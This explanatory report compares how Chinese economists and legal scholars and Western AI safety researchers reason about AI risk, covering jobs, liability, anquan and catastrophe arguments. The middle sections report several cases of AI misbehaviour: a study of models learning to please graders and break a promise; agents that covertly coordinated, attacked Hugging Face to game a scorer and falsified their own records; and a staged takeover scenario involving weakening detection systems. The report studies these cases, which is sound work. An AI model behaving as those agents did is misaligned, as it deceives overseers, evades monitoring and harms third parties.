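# How Chinese economists and legal scholars reason about AI risk, compared with Western safety researchers

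## Who is being compared, and what does each side mean by AI risk?

Researchers in different professions mean different things by the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In China, economists and legal scholars mostly write about lost jobs, unequal incomes, liability and national security, which they expect the state to manage while the technology spreads. In North America and Britain, much of the best-known work comes from AI alignment and safety researchers, who worry most that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. But some Chinese legal scholars write about human control of AI, and some Western specialists think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already happening.

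### Chinese economists and legal scholars

Zhou Hui, who works on internet law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), leads the team behind a model AI law. CASS is the state's main research academy for the social sciences and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. The model law is a scholars' draft, a text without official status that legal academics write in the hope that legislators will borrow from it. A group led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, a specialist law university in Beijing, wrote another. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI tools.

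The economists include those at Peking University's National School of Development, which is both a teaching faculty and a think tank. The Central Party School trains senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party, and its newspaper, Study Times, publishes policy essays for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, named two specialist technology policy bodies whose work contributes to AI rulemaking: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

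To a Chinese lawyer, AI risk can mean that somebody loses money and the law has to settle who pays. For example, Zhejiang University published a second version of its own draft AI law on 7 November 2026, and the journalist 杨 (2026) introduced it in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* with everyday disputes. If an AI agent orders the wrong meal, must the user bear the cost? If a user lets an agent make payments, does the agent gain legal authority to act for that user towards others? An economist asks a similar question about a whole workforce, namely who gains from automation and who bears the loss.

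### How Chinese scholars reach the state

Academics have considerable influence on AI policy in China. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that company executives dominate AI policy debate in the United States, whereas Chinese business leaders are less willing and less free to take part. Professors fill the government's advisory bodies instead. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls academics "main conduits for policy ideas" and adds that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. This also narrows what scholars are likely to propose.

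*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the economy and society, the ideology of the Party and its leader Xi Jinping, a "world of ideas" where academics, journalists and companies argue, and the ministries that write the rules. Proposals move back and forth between these layers rather than straight down a chain of command. In 2020, for example, a magazine article that drew on Chinese sociologists of labour showed how delivery apps pushed couriers into danger. The public was furious, and within about a year regulators had expanded rules first conceived for online content to protect workers whose schedules were set by algorithms.

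Advisory posts are scholars' most direct route to influencing policy. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021. One norm was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Outsiders are unlikely to find much clearer evidence of the committee's influence, though the resemblance does not prove that it persuaded anyone. Some posts are international. While helping to lead the scholars' draft, Zhang Linghan was also one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations advisory body on AI, according to Global Times.

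Officials also commission work. A government office asked a CASS team to draft a law on personal information, and the team delivered its draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that draft was visible in the law that took effect in 2021, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Economists may have received a commission more recently. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports, strictly as a rumour, that Vice Premier He Lifeng ordered a study of AI's effect on employment. Sheehan has heard of no results.

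Chinese scholars also appear in the Party press. Professor Zou Zugeng wrote on AI and the rule of law for Guangming Daily, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals. The translator Cowhig (2026) notes in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* that the Party's ideological journal, Qiushi, reprinted the article. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Xue Lan and two scholars of international relations on its theory page, and Tracking People's Daily covered the interview for English readers in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Such articles are hard to interpret as evidence of influence, because some prepare the ground for a policy, as Sheehan points out, and others explain a decision that leaders have already made.

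Draft laws are the most visible route and currently the busiest. The CASS team published its first version, which came from an academy research project, in August 2023. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, has thirty authors. Zhejiang University released its own draft on 24 September 2026, with ninety-nine articles in eight chapters, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). None of these texts is binding. China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The fate of the 2005 privacy draft is a warning that much of the scholars' wording may not survive.

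Writing for officials also affects how experts discuss AI risk. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers discuss four texts by Chinese officials, state bodies and academics, and Creemers finds a very common pattern in them. The writers study a new technology's features, diagnose its likely benefits and dangers, and then prescribe how the authorities should guide its further use. An expert who follows this pattern will tend to focus on dangers that a ministry can address.

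### Western alignment and safety researchers

The Western researchers in this comparison are mostly computer scientists, with some philosophers, mathematicians and policy analysts. Many work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, or in government. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced systems, and the American one has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of the researchers' work is technical, such as testing whether a model can help a novice launch a cyberattack, or looking for training methods that make it behave honestly.

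Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A system can be highly competent and still pursue something else. For example, if programmers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop an AI system. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer is a malfunction, because its operators can still switch it off or retrain it. (Chinese authors use their own term for loss of control more broadly.)

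Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger. The harm might come from a person who uses AI to make a dangerous pathogen, or from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, where people survive but never regain the power to decide their own future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could recover. Safety researchers often discuss both kinds of risk in connection with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

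The best-known statement of the Western position is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not speak for all of Western science, since AI researchers disagree about whether powerful systems could ever threaten humanity and, if so, how soon. Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy would rather talk about biased sentencing algorithms or the use of AI to choose military targets.

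### Chinese AI scientists

Chinese scientists who build and study AI systems form a third group, and many of its prominent members have views on catastrophic risk closer to those of Western safety researchers than to those of Chinese economists and lawyers. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 extinction statement and has warned the UN Security Council of the same danger. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves, arguing with his co-authors that the default result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures.

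Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives some reason to doubt that such remarks are meant for foreign audiences, since most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, and many of these come from talks to Chinese audiences that were not promoted abroad. The scientists also don't repeat a common line. At the conference where Yao spoke, Gao called human-level general AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

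People also work across professions. Xue Lan, a policy scholar, joined Yao and several Western scientists in a 2023 paper that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has promoted dialogue on AI with American think tanks for years. In February 2025, people from this circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues report that, as of mid-2025, the association did not test models itself, although several of its members did.

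This report compares Chinese economists and legal scholars with Western safety researchers, so the two groups differ in profession as well as country. This is the comparison's main hazard, because a difference in how they reason about AI risk may come from their training as economists, lawyers or computer scientists rather than from where they work.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety", the absence of accidents, and "security", the absence of threats. In July 2024, at a meeting called the Third Plenum, Party leaders adopted a plan for economic and social policy that contains this clause:

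> 建立人工智能安全监管制度

The AI clause in the Party's plan can mean either "establish a system for supervising AI safety" or "establish a system for supervising AI security". Under the first reading, officials might check whether models make dangerous errors or resist human correction. Under the second, they might guard models against hackers, foreign interference or politically hostile content. The Party's English version uses "safety", but in the preceding clause it translates the same Chinese word as "security", in "cybersecurity".

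The clause appears in a passage on public emergencies, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards. From this context, Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not chatbot censorship, which they addressed elsewhere in the plan. This is persuasive up to a point, but the Party's official explainer later listed risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which are closer to the concerns of economists and diplomats than to those of alignment researchers.

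In other documents anquan is largely about politics. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* translates a draft national standard whose Chinese title uses the word twice, rendered once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". The translators note that the standard's main purpose is to stop AI systems from producing content that the Party finds objectionable. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines the finished rules. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had helped to write these standards. Western analysts had welcomed the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. China Media Project thinks they were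 too quick to do so, and its point about the word is fair, because a company that promises anquan can have censorship in mind as well as dangerous capabilities.

Still, the official meaning has been widening. A high-level readout in 2025 included "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems", which the newsletter AI Safety in China ranks among the most specific official language on AI safety at that point. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), Xi raised both practical and existential AI risk in a July 2026 speech and called for new laws. Translators have also begun to give both meanings of the Chinese word. A think tank's 2018 report was translated as an "AI Security White Paper", whereas ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the same word in a 2025 report as "Safety/Security".

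### Development and security

Official Chinese writing usually pairs anquan with development (发展), which commits the state to pursuing growth and protection from danger together. Even the safety association launched in 2025 uses this pairing. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name translates as the research network for AI "development and anquan".

If development and security are both duties of the state, slow progress counts as a danger too. Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A Western safety researcher who proposes delaying a powerful model sees the delay mainly as a way to reduce risk. An adviser who accepts the saying thinks the delay also creates risk, because it leaves China poorer and more exposed to its rivals.

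Legal scholars work within this frame. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily (法治日报), Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS Institute of Law says that AI legislation must treat development and security as a unity. He calls for bottom-line thinking, which means planning for the worst case and setting limits that nobody may cross. He also wants the law to give innovation a prominent place, remove institutional obstacles to AI, and fill gaps on data, intellectual property and liability.

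The formula leaves open how much weight each half should get, and the balance has shifted over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy since 2017 has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how strong China's leaders believe its technology and economy are. In 2023, for example, regulators first issued restrictive draft rules on generative AI, then settled on a final text with equal emphasis on development and security, at a time when the leadership wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Around then, according to Sheehan, the leadership also chose the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate AI policy, because it did not want to leave the field mainly to the internet regulator, whose job is to control content. In November 2026, the commission's Wang Ruomeng announced faster work on an AI law, a promise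 that covered both halves: legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and anquan standards for the whole life cycle of AI.

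## Why do Western safety researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe?

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has four premises. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their designers intend. Many goals would give a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid correction. And if people lost control of such a system, they might never regain control. Anyone who accepts all four premises has to take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, though the premises don't show how likely one is. Recent evidence supports some of them much better than others.

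### Systems that exceed people

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves, according to a company figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If the trend continues, AI systems could do most of the research that produces their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

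Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist in that headline, thinks the present speed of progress could last until then. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a system would not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough" of their abilities. A system that could break into computers, run a business and persuade officials could do great damage even if it could not do manual work such as repairing a bicycle.

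The figures on code and working days measure how much work machines do, not whether they could direct research without people, and critics doubt that they can yet. Still, heavy automation may be enough to pass flaws from one model to the next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors".

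### Goals that training fails to instil

Engineers train a modern AI model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and keeping whatever scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. This is why Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Two different goals can score equally well in training but lead to different behaviour later. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as learning to collect the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

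In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more worrying version of this mistake. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which is often another program, scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model might therefore learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what users or developers want. The two normally coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

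The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a particular style of code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then measured how often each copy used the style that graders reward in the first set of documents, and subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's. If the first copy used it in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

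The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, but it stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The researchers then tried the same method on honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

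This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The versions came from a single run and had not gone through safety training, so they were not models OpenAI released, and breaking a promise in a coding test is very different from seizing power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, which is a much narrower aim than a long-term plot. The more serious implication is for testing, because a model that wants good marks will also try to get them on safety tests. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave when nobody is grading.

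Developers can improve a model's goals, and Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Rewarding good conduct works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. OpenAI also monitors what its models write while they reason, but Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning.

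### Reasons to acquire resources and avoid correction

Safety researchers argue that an unintended goal could be dangerous even if, like most goals, it has nothing to do with hurting people. Nearly any ambitious goal, they say, is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access to other systems, and harder to reach after somebody has switched the system off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea, often called instrumental convergence, in 2012. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect."

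Part of the argument depends only on a system being good at finding means to an end. That part would still apply if, as some optimists say, AI will lack the drives that make animals compete because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided some evidence about whether real systems behave as the argument predicts.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. The company invited three outside researchers to investigate what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000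 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three investigators instead found that most agents joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a general way to cheat, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had succeeded in falsifying parts, though only on a small scale.

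The incident fits the theory of instrumental convergence quite well. Nobody told the agents to attack a company, but access to outside computers and control over their own records were useful even for passing a test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that some agents joined the attack to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. METR, the evaluation group that employs Wijk and Cotra, has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, so the incident was not isolated.

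However, the agents did not try to gain lasting power or harm people. Greenblatt notes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they aimed their tampering at the scorer. The investigators' knowledge was also limited, because they concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

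One of the three nevertheless thinks the incident was most of the way to something far worse. In a personal essay, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judges it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when she compares it with the cheating known six months earlier. The takeover she has in mind would start inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers.
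2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them, and draw newer and more capable models into the operation.
3. The company hands over more of its work to these models, until they control the development of future AI.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same models, which can then seize power by force.

Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of her August essay. She presents the later steps as plausible, and her percentage is a personal judgement that no measurement supports. The July agents showed that they could coordinate and, to some extent, cover their tracks. Cotra thinks they could easily have been more careful if they had wanted to fool people instead of a scorer.

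### Failures that people cannot reverse

Hugging Face could investigate the attack and repair its systems, but safety researchers fear a failure after which nobody could do the same. Paul Christiano is a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". He added that most people could then die, in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

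This premise divides experts more than their values do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI risk from hundreds of podcast interviews. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned forecasts or causes, and only 11% concerned what is good or bad. Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree that human extinction is unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to advance gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy replies that cybersecurity teams can recover from their mistakes, whereas an existential failure allows "no second chance".

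The recent incidents don't settle this. People have recovered from every AI failure so far, as LeCun would predict, but Yampolskiy would also expect this until the first failure too big to repair. The premise is therefore the hardest of the four to test, and the policies that safety researchers recommend depend on it more than on the other three.

People can learn from accidents they recover from. After a plane crash, investigators study the cause, courts compensate the victims' families, and regulators change the rules. A society that works this way can reasonably judge a technology by its usual results and correct the exceptions. But an AI catastrophe could leave no court or regulator to respond, so safety researchers look at the worst outcome they consider plausible and want protection in place before any harm appears. Axios compares the position to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers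 that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe, a risk few people would accept.

Researchers and companies have proposed ways to slow AI development or set conditions on it. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a "brake pedal" on AI development (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. Pachocki wants developers to meet mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, before they build more powerful systems.

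Some safety researchers acknowledge that acting early has downsides. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models is that people will need them for defence, for example to secure critical computer systems before hostile agents can break in, so delay could also leave the public exposed. This argument resembles the Chinese saying that failing to develop is itself a threat to security, but Pachocki concludes that no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

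### The warnings from Anthropic in September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, publicly resigned. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

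A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior staff at AI companies tend to be the most worried. Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible rivals would build it first.

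The warnings were about future systems. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger later clarified that today's models are low risk.

Critics suspected that such warnings were a sales pitch for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may attract investors, or regulation that keeps smaller rivals out. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that companies invite this suspicion when they warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But the suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because someone who wanted to raise Anthropic's value would be unlikely to quit and accuse it of acting irresponsibly.

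Whether or not the warnings are sincere, they are evidence of what some well-informed people believe. These researchers can see models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they published no new findings with their warnings. The warnings still had an immediate political effect. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

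### The objection that institutions set the pace

Many Western specialists accept that AI is powerful but reject the argument for sudden catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation depends more on "human and organizational change" than on what the models can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. Such delays would also give governments time to notice problems and respond.

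Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to improving itself. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Pachocki partly agrees, saying that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others.

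They take the danger seriously enough to want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so that society gets an early warning. They treat alignment as one defence among several, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from any source, the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is safer from an attack, whether it comes from an AI system or a criminal.

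Pachocki and Cotra wrote before this essay appeared, but their arguments can be used to answer it. An AI system with uneven abilities could still be dangerous if it were strong in the right areas, such as hacking. Delays that slow honest companies, such as the clinical trials the law requires of drug companies, might also do little to slow a system that ignores rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not wait for anyone's permission. And the takeover Cotra describes starts inside an AI company, which probably adopts new AI faster than any hospital or ministry.

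It would be natural to doubt the last step of that story, in which models seize power because governments and militaries already depend on them.

Officials would have to buy the models, trust them and give them authority, which are the kinds of institutional change that Kapoor and colleagues describe as slow. The objection from Kapoor and colleagues is therefore stronger against a sudden collapse of society than against a takeover of an AI company.

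### Takeover and disruption

Most Western writers who discuss loss of control have a takeover in mind, in which a capable system with the wrong goals escapes its overseers. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and shows that definitions differ. Some writers count any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system and serious harm could follow. Others require the system to actively undermine human control. Another group of researchers grades cases by severity and duration. The Hugging Face attack might count as a brief loss of control under a broad definition, but it would rank low on duration.

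The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, describes a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The systems would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In early 2026, the experts concluded that AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario and that there was too little evidence to predict when they might, Computer Weekly reported. In the July attack, which came after this assessment, agents evaded some of the limits on them but did not pursue plans over months or years.

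Chin and colleagues propose a wider account. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Suppose a city relies on automated logistics for its food and no longer employs anyone who understands the software. If deliveries fail, the residents have lost control of their food supply, even though the software had no goals of its own.

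Other researchers apply similar reasoning to whole societies. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described a gradual process in which the economy, culture and the state stop serving human preferences, though every step could be legal and even popular. For instance, companies might replace workers with AI because their competitors do, until most people have little economic influence left.

This account doesn't require superintelligence or machines that resist correction. Better alignment of individual models might not prevent the outcome, because a model could do exactly what its owner wanted while people in general lost influence. A drawback of the wider definition is that it covers much more than catastrophe. Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people have been losing control for a long time. But the definition brings some Western safety research much closer to the questions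 Chinese economists usually start with, about who still has work and income once machines can do most jobs.

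## Why do Chinese economists put jobs and distribution first?

Wages are how most people get a share of what an economy produces, so an economist who expects machines to take over work has to ask who will still have an income. In China this is also a question of stability. A professor at Renmin University in Beijing warned in *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (China Education Daily, 2026) that letting AI replace workers unchecked would cause more unemployment than society could bear and provoke huge resistance to development. By this reasoning, protecting jobs also helps AI spread, because people who lose their livelihoods may try to stop it.

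Chinese economists came late to the subject of AI and work. When Peking University held a seminar on it in June 2024, the newsletter Geopolitechs found relatively little Chinese research on the topic. By 2026, Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), had written a book about it.

### Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear

In the introduction to *New Trends in China's Employment*, Cai (2026) argues that AI both destroys and creates jobs, but that the losses often come earlier and are larger. The new jobs tend to require more human capital (workers' skills and knowledge), so their number can grow only as fast as people learn. Cai writes that machines appear to be replacing people, but in essence people with more human capital are replacing people with less.

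Incentives widen the gap. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026) translates a front-page article that Cai wrote for Study Times in June 2026. In it, he argues that replacing workers brings an immediate market return, whereas creating jobs often brings a social return that takes years to arrive. A company that replaces ten clerks with software saves ten salaries straight away. If it invented a new kind of work for them instead, much of the benefit would go to their families, the shops they use and their future employers. Cai wants the government to pay for some of that benefit in advance. He accepts that job creation could outpace destruction in the long run.

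In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, an essay from 2024, Cai lists where workers can go when AI takes their jobs:

- better jobs that demand higher skills
- worse jobs in less productive industries
- services such as live performance, where machines can't easily raise productivity
- jobs supplying things that people do not yet know they want
- activities that society decides to count as work and pay for, such as writing without a publisher

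Cai argues that the better jobs optimists usually have in mind go mostly to people other than those who lost the old ones, and that the two groups may not even belong to the same generation. For example, a fifty-year-old bookkeeper gains little when a graduate finds work maintaining accounting software.

All this describes what Cai calls the first phase, which he thinks China has already entered. In the second phase, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace all human jobs. Skill differences between workers then stop mattering, because no amount of training keeps anyone ahead of AI. Cai says this forecast depends on whether predictions of human-level AI prove credible, but he thinks early signs are visible.

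Cai, China's leading labour economist, takes seriously the first premise of the Western argument for catastrophe, that AI may come to exceed people at most tasks. He draws a different conclusion from it. He borrows the word "alignment", but wants to align AI with "an employment-friendly model of development". If an employer tells an AI system to do the work of its whole accounts department and the system does so faithfully, a Western researcher could call the system aligned, but it might not meet Cai's standard because the accounts staff could lose their jobs.

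### Why the youngest and oldest workers suffer first

Cai writes in Study Times that large language models have roughly reached the average human level in many white-collar tasks. Workers below that level lose out first, particularly young people with only entry-level skills and older people who struggle with digital tools. Cai expects the threat to spread from workers with average skills to those with the highest expertise, and to manual workers as companies combine AI with robots.

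China's demography makes this worse. Demand for human capital normally peaks in the middle of working life, but Cai describes China's profile as increasingly U-shaped, with more weight at the start and end. The government is also gradually raising the retirement age, although people become less likely to work as they get older.

*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that youth unemployment reached a record 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026. These figures can't show how much AI contributed, because a long property slump and weak hiring by private companies also hurt young people.

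### Why productivity gains do not distribute themselves

Cai rejects the idea that the wealth AI creates will trickle down. He quotes the American investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technology-driven productivity as the main source of higher wages and new jobs. Cai finds some merit in this view, but thinks ordinary people will benefit only if work is available to all groups, productivity rises across many industries, and institutions distribute the gains.

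One obstacle is that digital businesses often have increasing returns. An AI model is expensive to build but much cheaper to supply to each additional customer, so the biggest company can pull further ahead of its rivals. Cai fears monopolies that employ few people. Capital also earns more relative to labour, and inventors of a technology earn more than those who only adopt it.

Another obstacle, in Cai's view, is that people who lose their jobs move into less productive work. Cai calls this a "reverse Kuznets process" because the economist Simon Kuznets described development as workers moving into more productive industries, such as from farms to factories. Suppose a bank automates its back office and the clerks start delivering meals. The bank becomes more productive, but the clerks become less so, and they hold down couriers' pay by competing for the same work.

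Services could absorb some of these workers at better wages. As people grow richer they want more care, teaching and live music, but this work is hard to speed up, so its cost rises relative to that of other goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Cai thinks such services could provide jobs, provided somebody pays for them. He suggests subsidising these jobs, and even preserving bookshops for their cultural and nostalgic value.

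Li and Wang (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, reviewed research on AI and inequality for Peking University. They conclude that the effect depends on whether companies adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces or assists, and how firms and institutions respond. They want better measures of adoption, because AI does not yet do every job it could do.

Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, are more pessimistic. They start from a standard model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks. Machines take over some tasks, while new tasks appear that people do better. When Bai and colleagues add machines that learn by themselves, the expected effects on unemployment and income polarisation get worse. A possible reason is that such machines may take over the new tasks too.

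Their remedy is a planned cut in legal working hours. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and automation reduces the work by a tenth, a 36-hour week could in principle keep them all employed. But shorter hours alone do not determine who gets the gains, because somebody still has to decide whether workers receive 40 hours' pay or 36.

### Living wages, pensions and income support

Cai wants much lower thresholds for social security, so that it reaches many more people. In his account, nobody can say which degree or trade will protect a worker, so it makes little sense to reserve help for those who prepared badly. Targeting also becomes impractical, because when a translator stops getting work, an official may be unable to tell whether the cause is AI, a weak economy or the translator's own choices.

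He proposes several changes:

- **Living wages.** China's minimum wage would gradually move towards a living wage, which is enough to meet a household's basic needs.
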